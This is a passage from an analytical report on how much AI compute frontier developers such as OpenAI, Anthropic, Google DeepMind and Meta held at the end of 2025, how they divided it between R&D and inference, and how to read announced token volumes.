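Epoch AI uses the memo but gives the figure a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW, with a median of 1,377 MW. Converting power to H100e is more complicated than for OpenAI because Anthropic uses several kinds of chips. Amazon's Trainium2 provides about 754 H100e per megawatt, and the Nvidia chips and Google TPUs in the rest of the fleet provide about 977. If Trainium2 takes 52% of the power, the average is about 865, and the median comes to 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, so the estimate depends mostly on the power figure.

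If Anthropic had paid OpenAI's prices and grown on the same schedule, its spending, 42% of OpenAI's, would have bought about 690,000 H100e. To reach 1.19 million, it would have had to pay a little over 40% less per H100e-hour, add much of its capacity late in the year, or do some of both. Epoch AI considers both explanations possible, and adds that the memo and the reported cloud bill may not count the same things. The spending figure is also uncertain, because Epoch AI based its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 finances on press reports of the company's "optimistic" projections from December of that year. Anthropic's stock market filing is a better source for annual totals.

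The spending figures suggest that OpenAI's memo overstated Anthropic's capacity. OpenAI's motives don't help explain this conflict, because a company writing to its own investors would want its lead to look large and would probably understate a rival's capacity.

The best independent check comes from chip counts. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, and Epoch AI estimates that it held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 at the end of 2025. A campus in Mississippi with another 200,000 probably serves Anthropic too. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, or over 650,000 H100e. The memo-based model implies about 820,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, which could plausibly have grown to the April figure because the Indiana campus kept expanding in early 2026.

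Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total of 690,000 H100e looks too low. But nobody has a similar count of those chips, which make up more than half of the estimate. Anthropic probably had around a million H100e or more, but the 1.19 million figure is not a measurement.

### Labs inside larger companies

Outsiders can estimate how many chips Google and Meta own, but then have to work out what share their frontier labs get.

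For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025. Allowing for chips that were not yet running leaves 3.42 million. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind's models use some of that half, because businesses buy access to Google's Gemini models through the cloud. They also use some of the other half, for research and for consumer products. The calculation is:

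- DeepMind's share of the cloud half: 35%, with a range of 20% to 61%
- DeepMind's share of the other half: 57%, with a range of 40% to 81%
- DeepMind's share overall: 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%
- DeepMind's compute: 46% of 3.42 million, or about 1.58 million H100e

Only the 50-50 split between cloud and non-cloud comes from Google, and it isn't clear whether Google measured it in power, dollars or computing speed. The other two shares are informed guesses. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that training for DeepMind takes about 40% of Google's compute. Since training isn't part of the cloud business, it would use 80% of the non-cloud half. The remaining 20% would have to run the Gemini app, AI answers in search, advertising and everything else, which is hard to believe. At least one of the two figures, Google's 50% or SemiAnalysis's 40%, is probably wrong, or they measure different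 things.

Company accounts are weaker evidence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on what it calls "Alphabet-level activities", which are mostly shared AI research. That is nearly 90% of OpenAI's $19 billion in R&D expenses, which suggests that DeepMind's research effort was similar in size. But Alphabet's figure also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and Google pays much less for its own chips than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's. Epoch AI treats this comparison as only mild evidence that DeepMind had on the order of a million H100e for research.

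Similarly, Meta had about 1.72 million H100e in operation, but much of this runs the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates the frontier lab's share at 52%, with a range of 33% to 81% that it describes as "vibe-sy". The evidence is mainly SemiAnalysis's estimates and some offhand remarks on a podcast.

Meta said that most of its capital spending in 2025 would go to its core business, but this is compatible with a very wide range of splits between recommenders and generative AI. Suppose that 70% of the spending was for AI and 51% was for the core business. If the 30% that wasn't for AI all went to the core business, recommenders could account for as little as 21% of the total, which would leave 70% of Meta's AI spending for generative AI. But "most" could also mean 80%, in which case generative AI's share would be much smaller.

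Meta also rents some compute. When a buyer discloses nothing about its spending, a supplier's accounts can still set an upper limit on it. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that only two customers each provided more than 10% of its $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Those were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta was paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year.

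SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate, because nearly all of it was at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX has said how many chips it installed there. One site had about 276,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and the other had at least 278,000. The main remaining uncertainty is whether the next batch of chips was already running.

| Developer | Main evidence | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
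|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power disclosure | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and a guessed share | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | Power figure in OpenAI's memo | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and a guessed share | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | Chips at known sites | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 |

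(The post in which Epoch AI introduced these estimates gives a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI, 615,000.)

Even when the chips at a site are counted accurately, the developer using them can change quickly. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of the older Memphis site and part of the newer one for $1.25 billion a month. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Several hundred thousand H100e could therefore move from one developer's total to another's within a few months without any change in the chips installed.

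### Models on a cloud company's service

It is unclear whether a developer's total should include the chips other companies use to run its models. The chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models could count as OpenAI's compute, because OpenAI earned money from their use until recently. But OpenAI can't move those chips to research when it needs them.

The two companies also account for sales through cloud services differently. Anthropic records all revenue from its models on cloud services, pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosted, and did not pay for the compute. Under an agreement renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI no longer gets a share. Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounting, so its total for Anthropic is meant to include third-party inference, but its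 total for OpenAI probably doesn't.

The published totals include third-party inference for Anthropic, where it makes up about 10% of the total, but not for OpenAI, where counting Microsoft's service could add up to roughly 25%. On these totals, OpenAI's fleet is about 1.5 times the size of Anthropic's. The ratio is 1.6 if third-party inference is excluded for both companies and about 1.8 if it is included for both, so a fair comparison needs to treat it the same way for each.

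The 10% is a rough figure. Epoch AI derives it from a report that Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in revenue shares in 2025. If those payments were 20% to 40% of the revenue from cloud services, that revenue was between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion, out of Anthropic's total of $4.5 billion. To reach 10%, Epoch AI assumes about $1 billion, near the bottom of that range, and allows for most of Anthropic's compute having gone to R&D. Strauss and O'Reilly put the cloud marketplaces at more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue in 2026, so the compute share has probably grown since 2025.

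Anthropic's accounting explains what its spending covers, but the estimate for the end of 2025 starts from the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo. That estimate is also uncertain because it isn't clear whether OpenAI included the chips that Amazon and Google use to sell access to Anthropic's models.

### How much of the world's compute this is

The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by then, but not all were running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if chips take one quarter to start running, or 12 million if they take two. That difference of about 4 million is more than twice OpenAI's fleet.

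With a lag of one quarter, the five developers used about 38% of the world's operating AI compute. A lag of two quarters would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta, which start from chip purchases, so the five would have about 5.7 million out of 12 million, or 47%. Epoch AI concludes that they probably used less than half. This is not certain, because third-party inference could add up to another five percentage points, which with the longer lag would bring the share to just over half.

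There is little good evidence on the lag between a chip's sale and its first use. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it took weeks. Overheating reportedly delayed many Blackwell installations in early 2025. Using a single average lag can also mislead. Suppose that cumulative sales triple in a year, and that a third of chips start operating immediately while the rest wait a full year. For every 3 chips sold to date, 1 was sold more than a year ago, so applying a one-year lag to all chips would give 1 in operation. The true number is a third of all 3 chips plus two-thirds of the 1 older chip, or about 1.7.

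Nobody has a full account of what uses the rest. Google's and Meta's recommender systems use a large part of it. Epoch AI also suggests that some goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and AI for images, audio, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon develop large models of their own, but outsiders don't know on what scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, but this doesn't show who uses it, because all of them except Meta are major cloud companies that rent part of theirs to others.

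## Dividing a company's compute between R&D and inference

A company's accounts are the best public evidence of how it divides its compute. Accountants usually put the cost of serving customers under "cost of revenue" and the cost of developing new models under research and development. If the accounts show how much of each was spent on compute, the inference share is the compute spending under cost of revenue divided by the compute spending in both categories.

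Few AI companies publish detailed accounts, but an analyst can estimate a company's inference spending from its revenue and gross margin alone. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue, so a company with $100 million in revenue and a 60% margin spent $40 million serving its customers. The estimate treats all of that $40 million as compute.

### OpenAI

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending starts from three press-reported figures: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years". Amortizing a cost spreads it over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion was only the part charged to 2024. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI amortizes over two years and therefore put actual 2024 spending on research compute at $2 billion. It then added training and research together because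 outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them.

The result is $5 billion for R&D and just under $2 billion for inference, an inference share of 26%. The two-year assumption is a guess, but changing it has little effect on the share, which would be 31% if OpenAI charged the whole cost to one year and 23% if it spread the cost over three.

The underlying documents are a bigger weakness. OpenAI showed them to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. Epoch AI checked them against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and found that $1.8 billion of inference implies a plausible margin of about 50%. This test is loose, because inference spending of $1.4 billion would imply a margin of 62% and $2.2 billion would imply 41%, and neither margin would be absurd. With the same total, that range of spending would put the inference share between 21% and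 32%.

Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs. Most of that was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price ($1.50 to $3 per H100-hour). Values near the middle of these ranges give

**63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million**.

With every input at the top of its range, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of R&D compute spending. So the $500 million estimate is imprecise, but final runs almost certainly accounted for a minority of the total.

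The roughly even split reported for 2025 has no itemized breakdown like the one for 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, so an even split would mean about $8 billion for inference.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 later leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, summarizes them as showing revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs paid to Microsoft. That is about $17 billion, which fits the reported cloud bill reasonably well, although OpenAI has other suppliers and may pay Microsoft for more than compute. The Microsoft figure does not separate spending on R&D compute from spending on inference.

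An even split between R&D and inference would put inference spending at 62% of revenue, up from 49% in 2024. That increase could be right if OpenAI's free services grew faster than its sales, but "about even" may also somewhat overstate inference's share.

R&D expenses are a poor measure of R&D compute. OpenAI's $19 billion in R&D expenses for 2025 exceeded its entire reported cloud bill, so at least $2.7 billion must have been spent on something other than cloud services, such as salaries.

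### Anthropic in 2025

For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to use the gross margin. The press reports of the company's projections for the year gave $4.5 billion in revenue, a 40% gross margin and $4.1 billion spent on training its models. The calculation is short:

1. Cost of revenue is 60% of $4.5 billion, or $2.7 billion.
2. Treating all of that as inference makes total compute $2.7 billion + $4.1 billion = $6.8 billion.
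3. The inference share is $2.7 billion ÷ $6.8 billion, or 40%.

Anthropic's stock market filing now makes it possible to check parts of this. Audited revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, which is close to the projection. The projected compute total of $6.8 billion also looks right. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $4.38 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, including about $2.05 billion in the third quarter. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent about $3.4 billion. If spending in the fourth quarter of 2025 was between those two quarterly figures, the total for the year was between $6.4 billion and $7.8 billion.

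The division of that total is less certain, because cost of revenue can include more than compute. Software companies often include customer support and payment processing. If Anthropic included the $360 million in revenue shares that it reportedly paid its cloud partners in cost of revenue, inference cost at most $2.34 billion, and its share of the total was about 36%.

The estimate of inference's share could instead be too low, because a company may record compute for free users as a marketing expense, which keeps it out of the gross margin. The filing limits the size of this error. If total compute was $7.8 billion, the top of the range, about $1 billion is missing from the estimate. Even if all of that went to free users, inference's share would rise only to 47%. This assumes that the $4.1 billion for training is accurate and includes no inference for free users.

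### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic, but their accounts are better evidence. Both Chinese developers listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents contain separate spending lines. Epoch AI collected these lines alongside its figures for Anthropic:

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
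|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| **Inference share of compute** | **40%** | **21%** | **5%** |

The two Chinese companies' models may get more use than their low inference shares suggest. Both companies publish most of their models, and when someone else runs a published model, the compute doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. A company's inference share can also be low even when it spends a lot on inference relative to revenue. MiniMax spent 72 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue, more than the 60 cents implied for Anthropic, but its inference share is low because its R&D spending was so large compared with its sales.

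Denain and Wu point out that the R&D compute line in Z.ai's listing documents covers only what it paid other companies for computing. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, and the documents don't show how much of that cost belongs to R&D. Its R&D compute cost is therefore probably somewhat higher than $183 million.

Denain and Wu also used the two companies' accounts to estimate the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs. They matched a year of spending to the models released in a year that started one quarter later, since a company pays for training before it releases the result. Then they converted each model's training compute into dollars:

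**Cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization) × price per chip-hour**

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Training a model with 10^24 operations on Nvidia H800s (a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips) at 23% utilization would take about 1.2 million chip-hours and, at $2.12 per chip-hour, cost about $2.6 million. Across Denain and Wu's ranges for utilization and price, the cost runs from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

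Final training runs accounted for an estimated 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, which would leave a larger share for final runs. Of the two, only MiniMax fits that idea, and its figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is about 12%.

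The MiniMax figures need correcting before anyone reuses them. Denain and Wu give the company's R&D compute as $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, while Epoch AI's table gives $142 million for only the last three of those quarters. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on R&D compute in the last quarter of 2024. If the nine-month figure is correct and MiniMax spent another $35 million that quarter, the share for final runs falls from 22.6% to about 18%.

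Denain and Wu also give two ranges for utilization during reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Using the middle of the lower range would make reinforcement learning about three times as expensive. Neither problem changes the inference shares in the table much.

### What Anthropic's prospectus separates

Anthropic has hundreds of times the revenue of MiniMax or Z.ai, but press accounts of its prospectus disagree about the split between R&D and inference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that expense as a single figure for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.286 billion. Forlini reports $5.6 billion of compute and $11.6 billion of revenue for the second quarter. Neither compute figure separates inference from R&D.

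Anthropic reported its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the amendment also gives a total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Sacra puts compute and infrastructure expense at $9.863 billion for the quarter and $18.808 billion for the nine months. The amendment divides the quarter's compute spending by type of contract rather than between R&D and inference, with $5.0 billion under short-term commitments.

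Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's cost of revenue for the tokens it served to customers was $2.4 billion, and its spending on computing and infrastructure for R&D was $9.7 billion. These add up to $12.1 billion, about a third more than the total compute expense of $8.945 billion, so at least one of the two figures must include costs other than compute.

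The problem is probably the $9.7 billion figure, which alone exceeds the total. It may be Anthropic's entire R&D expense, including salaries. The company's operating costs were about $17 billion in the half-year, which is large enough to include an R&D expense of that size.

If the $2.4 billion is correct and is all compute, then serving customers took 27% of Anthropic's compute spending. That agrees with Downing's finding that less than a third went to customers. However, both figures could come from the same line of the accounts, so their agreement doesn't confirm how Anthropic defines that line.

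There is also some reason to doubt that the figure is comparable with the estimate for 2025. Kahn reports that cost of revenue rose 135% in a year, which puts it at about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Subtracting this from Epoch AI's $2.7 billion for the full year gives the second half:

| Period | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Implied gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion | 12% |
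| July–December 2025 | $3.4 billion | $1.7 billion | 51% |
| January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $2.4 billion | 85% |

From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, revenue would have grown almost fivefold while the cost of serving customers rose by about 40%. Cheaper inference and higher prices could explain some of this difference. The 2025 estimate, which relies on a press report, may also include costs that Anthropic excludes from its cost of revenue. The total of $8.945 billion is reliable, but the 27% is provisional until Anthropic states how much compute each part of the business used.

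Revenue and total compute can't settle the question by themselves. In the second quarter of 2026, compute cost 48% of revenue. Even if Anthropic had used all of it to serve customers, 52% of revenue would have been left. Going further requires the gross margin, and small errors in the margin now matter much more than they did in 2025:

| Assumed gross margin, second quarter of 2026 | Implied inference spending | Share of $5.6 billion |
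|---|---|---|
| 85% | $1.7 billion | 31% |
| 75% | $2.9 billion | 52% |
| 65% | $4.1 billion | 73% |

An error of ten percentage points in the gross margin changes the inference share by about 21 points. In 2025, when revenue was smaller than compute spending, the same error would have changed it by only about 7 points. Using the 40% margin from 2025 would give an inference estimate of $7.0 billion, more than Anthropic's whole compute bill for the quarter. For a company whose revenue is well above its compute costs, the gross margin method is useful only if the margin is known to within a few points.

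### Why equal spending can mean unequal compute

All of these shares measure spending. They equal shares of chips only if the company pays the same price for the chips it uses for each purpose.

Anthropic paid more than one price for compute in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that about half of its bill was for short-term compute, which is more expensive than long-term compute. If, for illustration, short-term compute costs twice as much per H100e-hour, the $5.0 billion spent on it buys only as much computing as $2.5 billion would under the long-term contracts. Short-term compute would then provide 34% of the chip-hours, although it makes up 51% of the bill.

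If Anthropic served customers entirely on the short-term chips and did all its R&D on its other chips, inference would take 51% of the money and 34% of the compute. If it did the reverse, inference would take 49% of the money and 66% of the compute. Two companies with almost identical accounts could therefore differ by nearly a factor of two in the share of compute they give to inference.

Anthropic probably uses both kinds of chips for both R&D and inference, so the real error should be smaller. But the company has no reason to spread the work evenly. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns workloads to chips across its cloud suppliers, partly to keep costs down. The software may well send inference to the chips that run it most cheaply.

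Chip utilization differs between training and inference, so converting chip time into operations has to account for that difference. An analyst who wants the split in operations also has to correct for price, and no leading developer publishes price or utilization by type of work.

### Inference missing from the accounts

Accounts also leave out work that the company doesn't pay for, such as Microsoft's third-party inference on OpenAI's models. If OpenAI's own compute is 100 units, split evenly, and third-party inference adds 25%, the adjustment looks like this:

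| | R&D | Inference | Total | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own compute | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| With third-party inference | 50 | 75 | 125 | 60% |

If the inference share is s and third-party inference adds a fraction a to the total, the new share is (s + a) / (1 + a). The adjustment is largest when the original share is low, because all of the added compute is inference. For example, if the original share is 26% and third-party inference adds 25% to total compute, the new share is 41%.

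Inference made up 26% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, not counting Microsoft's inference on OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's inference was probably significant but may have been smaller than OpenAI's own, because OpenAI's products reportedly brought in more revenue than Microsoft's equivalents. If Microsoft had spent as much on inference as OpenAI did, $1.8 billion, the inference share would have been $3.6 billion out of $8.6 billion, or 42%. Comparing the 26% for 2024 with the 60% for 2025, which includes Microsoft, would greatly exaggerate the shift toward inference.

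How a company accounts for free users can matter just as much. A developer might spend $50 million on R&D compute, $50 million on inference for paying customers and $20 million on inference for free users. If it records the free service as a cost of revenue, inference makes up 58% of its compute spending. If it records the free service as marketing and the analyst overlooks it, the share is 50%. If it records the free service as research, perhaps because it trains on the conversations, the share is 42%. The choice matters most for a company with a large free service, and the published estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic don't establish where either company records these costs.

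### Claims about the whole industry

Consultancies and market researchers publish industry-wide figures that often appear in discussions of AI's energy use and chip demand. Three recent ones seem to contradict each other. In the first, inference takes half of all compute in 2025 and two-thirds in 2026. In the second, it makes up 58.6% of a market in 2025, and in the third, training stays ahead of inference until 2033.

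The two-thirds figure comes from the consultancy Deloitte, which expects inference to account for "roughly two-thirds of all compute" in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. Deloitte has published no measurement or model behind these numbers. Its endnote cites a January 2025 World Economic Forum article by Rodrigo Liang. If the figures come from that article, those for 2025 and 2026 must be forecasts, because neither year's data existed yet. Liang also heads SambaNova, which sells chips for inference, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that inference is taking over.

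It's also unclear what "all compute" covers. Deloitte describes post-training and long reasoning as a mix of training and inference, and repeats an estimate that post-training uses 30 times the compute of the original training run. If that estimate is right, the split would depend almost entirely on whether post-training is counted as training or inference. Deloitte's figure adds no evidence beyond the companies' accounts, though it may turn out to be roughly correct.

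The 58.6% comes from a market forecast, The Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026), which puts "managed inference" at $23.1 billion in 2025 and training at $16.3 billion. Both figures are market sizes, meaning what customers pay for AI services, so they would leave out the compute that Google and Meta use on their own chips for their own products.

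It isn't clear whether Futurum's training market includes the frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent roughly $12 billion on R&D compute in 2025, according to the estimates given earlier. If Futurum counted that spending, only about $4 billion would be left for all other training customers worldwide. If it didn't, the 58.6% figure excludes two of the largest buyers of training compute.

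Futurum forecasts that inference and training together will reach $149 billion in 2030. By You's calculation, Anthropic's compute bill alone is already close to $40 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. Either Futurum is measuring a much narrower market or its forecast is far too low.

Market revenue also includes the seller's profit, which makes it a poor measure of compute. As a hypothetical example, if companies that sell managed inference spend half their revenue on compute, and training services sell for roughly the cost of their compute, the $23.1 billion in inference sales pays for about $11.6 billion of compute. Inference then makes up 58.6% of sales but only 41% of spending on compute.

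ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) gives the latest date for inference to overtake training, by 2033. It forecasts that in 2035 inference will use more than 45 gigawatts and training more than 35, so inference would still have only about 56% of the total.

ABI counts only cloud capacity that outside customers use, which again leaves out products that cloud companies run for themselves, such as Google's AI answers in search. It also counts fine-tuning, in which customers adapt an existing model to their own needs, as training. Both choices make inference look smaller than it would in a count of all AI computing. They may explain part of the eight-year gap between ABI's date and the others, but probably not all of it. ABI is also more cautious about demand, expecting inference to grow quickly only from 2030, as models improve and tokens become better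 value for businesses.

These three firms count such different things that each could be right about what it counts. Their figures therefore can't be averaged or used to check one another.

### Which estimates can be compared

| Estimate | Period | Inference share | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 26% | Company's compute spending | Press reports of investor documents |
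| OpenAI | 2025 | About 50% | Company's compute | Reported figures, not itemized |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 40% | Company's compute spending | Reported projections and gross margin |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | About 27%, provisional | Cost of revenue as a share of compute expense | Press accounts of the filing |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | 21% | Company's compute spending | Listing document |
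| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 5% | Company's compute spending | Listing document |
| Deloitte | 2026 | About 67% | "All compute", undefined | Cites an article from January 2025 |
| Futurum | 2025 | 58.6% | Market for managed services, in dollars | Market model |
| ABI Research | 2033 | Passes 50% | Cloud capacity used by outside customers, in gigawatts | Forecast |

The MiniMax and Z.ai figures are the most directly comparable, since both come from listing documents for the same stock exchange and cover overlapping months. The gap between 21% and 5% is too large for Z.ai's missing equipment costs to explain. If anything, adding those costs to R&D would widen it.

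Comparisons over time are riskier. Anthropic's apparent fall from 40% to 27% could be real, because R&D spending grew very quickly, but the two figures come from different sources and may use different definitions of cost of revenue. OpenAI's rise from 26% to about 50% is more likely to be real, because errors in the 2024 figures would have to be very large to produce it, but its exact size is uncertain.

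Comparing the shares of compute that OpenAI and Anthropic devoted to inference in 2025 requires treating third-party inference the same way for both. OpenAI's published 50% excludes it, while Anthropic's 40% includes it, at about a tenth of Anthropic's total compute. Including it for both gives about 60% for OpenAI and 40% for Anthropic, while excluding it gives 50% and 33%. Either way, OpenAI devoted a larger share of its compute to inference, by nearly 20 percentage points rather than the 10-point difference between the published figures.

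## Reading announcements of token volumes

A company's accounts show what it spent on compute, but not how much text its models processed. Outsiders rely on the text volumes that companies choose to announce, usually at a product event or on a call with investors. China's government also publishes a national total.

Announced token volumes may cover a minute, a day, a month or a quarter, so the first step is to convert them all to tokens per second. The divisor is 60 for a minute, 86,400 for a day, about 2.6 million for a 30-day month and about 7.8 million for a quarter.

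### The main announcements

Google publishes two series of token counts, one of which is a monthly total for all its products. In the speech *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive put this total at over 3,200 trillion tokens in May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that (Pichai, 2026).

The other series counts tokens that pass through Google's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, and Pichai reported more than 10 billion a few months later in *Q4 earnings call*. Pichai then reported more than 16 billion in *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) and about 22 billion in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). By October 2026 the rate was nearly 32 billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

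OpenAI announces only the rate at which its API processes tokens. It reported 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and more than 15 billion at the end of March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The March announcement included no token volume for ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users. Microsoft said in April 2025 that Foundry, its service for developers, had processed over 100 trillion tokens in a quarter, half of them in the last month (quoted in Tunguz, 2025, *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*).

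The head of China’s National Data Administration told reporters in March 2026 that the country's average daily token use had passed 140 trillion that month, according to Zhu's *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*.

| What the figure covers | Date | As announced | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | Spring 2024 | 9.7 trillion a month | 3.7 million |
| | May 2025 | About 480 trillion a month | 185 million |
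| | July 2025 | Over 980 trillion a month | 378 million |
| | May 2026 | Over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 1.23 billion |
| Google, API | October 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 117 million |
| | Early 2026 | Over 10 billion a minute | 167 million |
| | April 2026 | Over 16 billion a minute | 267 million |
| | May 2026 | About 19 billion a minute | 317 million |
| | July 2026 | About 22 billion a minute | 367 million |
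| | October 2026 | Nearly 32 billion a minute | 533 million |
| OpenAI, API | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 100 million |
| | March 2026 | Over 15 billion a minute | 250 million |
| Microsoft, Foundry API | March 2025 | 50 trillion in the month | 19 million |
| China, national total | Early 2024 | 100 billion a day | 1.2 million |
| | Start of 2025 | Over 1 trillion a day | 12 million |
| | End of 2025 | 100 trillion a day | 1.16 billion |
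| | March 2026 | Over 140 trillion a day | 1.62 billion |

### Mistakes with units and dates

Comparing Google's API rate with its monthly total gives a rough estimate of how much of its token volume comes from outside developers. In May 2026, the API processed about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 26% of that month's total. Using April's rate of 16 billion a minute with May's total gives 22%. Both calculations assume that the monthly total includes API traffic, which Pichai implied in his speech but didn't state.

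Confusing units causes much larger errors. Microsoft's 50 trillion tokens in a month is about 1.7 trillion a day, but Tunguz gives it as 1.7 trillion a month. In the article's summary, Google processes 574 times as many tokens as Foundry, a ratio that results from dividing Microsoft's daily figure by 30 again. The correct ratio is about 20, and even that compares all of Google's products in July with one Microsoft service in March.

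Readers could make the same kind of mistake with Pichai's speech, which mentions both top companies that process about a trillion tokens a day and Google Cloud customers that processed more than a trillion in a year. A trillion tokens a day is 365 times the rate of a trillion a year.

It also helps to find the original announcement. Constellation Research reported 8 billion tokens a minute from the October 2025 event, but OpenAI's own page gives 6 billion. If the 8 billion figure were right, OpenAI's API traffic would have grown 1.9-fold by the end of March 2026, rather than the 2.5-fold calculated from 6 billion. The investment firm a16z gives about 8.6 trillion tokens a day for October 2025. This matches OpenAI's figure, since 6 billion a minute is 8.64 trillion a day, but it may not be independent confirmation because a16z may have converted OpenAI's number.

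Growth rates calculated from announcements close together are unreliable. Google's API rate apparently rose 19% in the few weeks between its April and May announcements, then only 16% in the two months to July. Rounding could explain much of the difference, as could the measurement dates, which Google doesn't give. The rounded figures for July and October imply growth of 45%, but Rijo reports that Alphabet put it at 40%.

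Extrapolating from a short burst of growth is even riskier. Google's monthly token total doubled between May and July 2025. If it had kept doubling every two months, it would have reached about 31 quadrillion tokens by May 2026, roughly ten times what Google announced. Over those ten months, it actually doubled about every six months.

### China's official figure

Little is public about how Chinese officials count tokens. The best clue is that CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) attributes the 2025 figures to the National Data Resource Survey Report. The name suggests that companies reported their own volumes and officials added them up. It is unclear which companies took part, whether they all counted input and output the same way, and whether officials corrected for double counting.

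The geographic scope is also ambiguous. Zhu describes the figure as token usage in China, while Fortune (2026) describes it as the number of tokens China processes. The two would differ if Chinese data centers served many foreign customers, which is plausible because Global Times (2026) describes selling tokens abroad as a growing business for Chinese developers.

The published numbers are hard to reconcile with each other. According to the survey report, daily use rose from over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end, and China used 21.1 quadrillion tokens over the whole year. Fujian provincial government (2026) carries a news report in which officials call this "exponential growth". Steady exponential growth from 1 to 100 would give a daily average of

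**(100 − 1) ÷ ln(100) ≈ 21.5 trillion tokens**,

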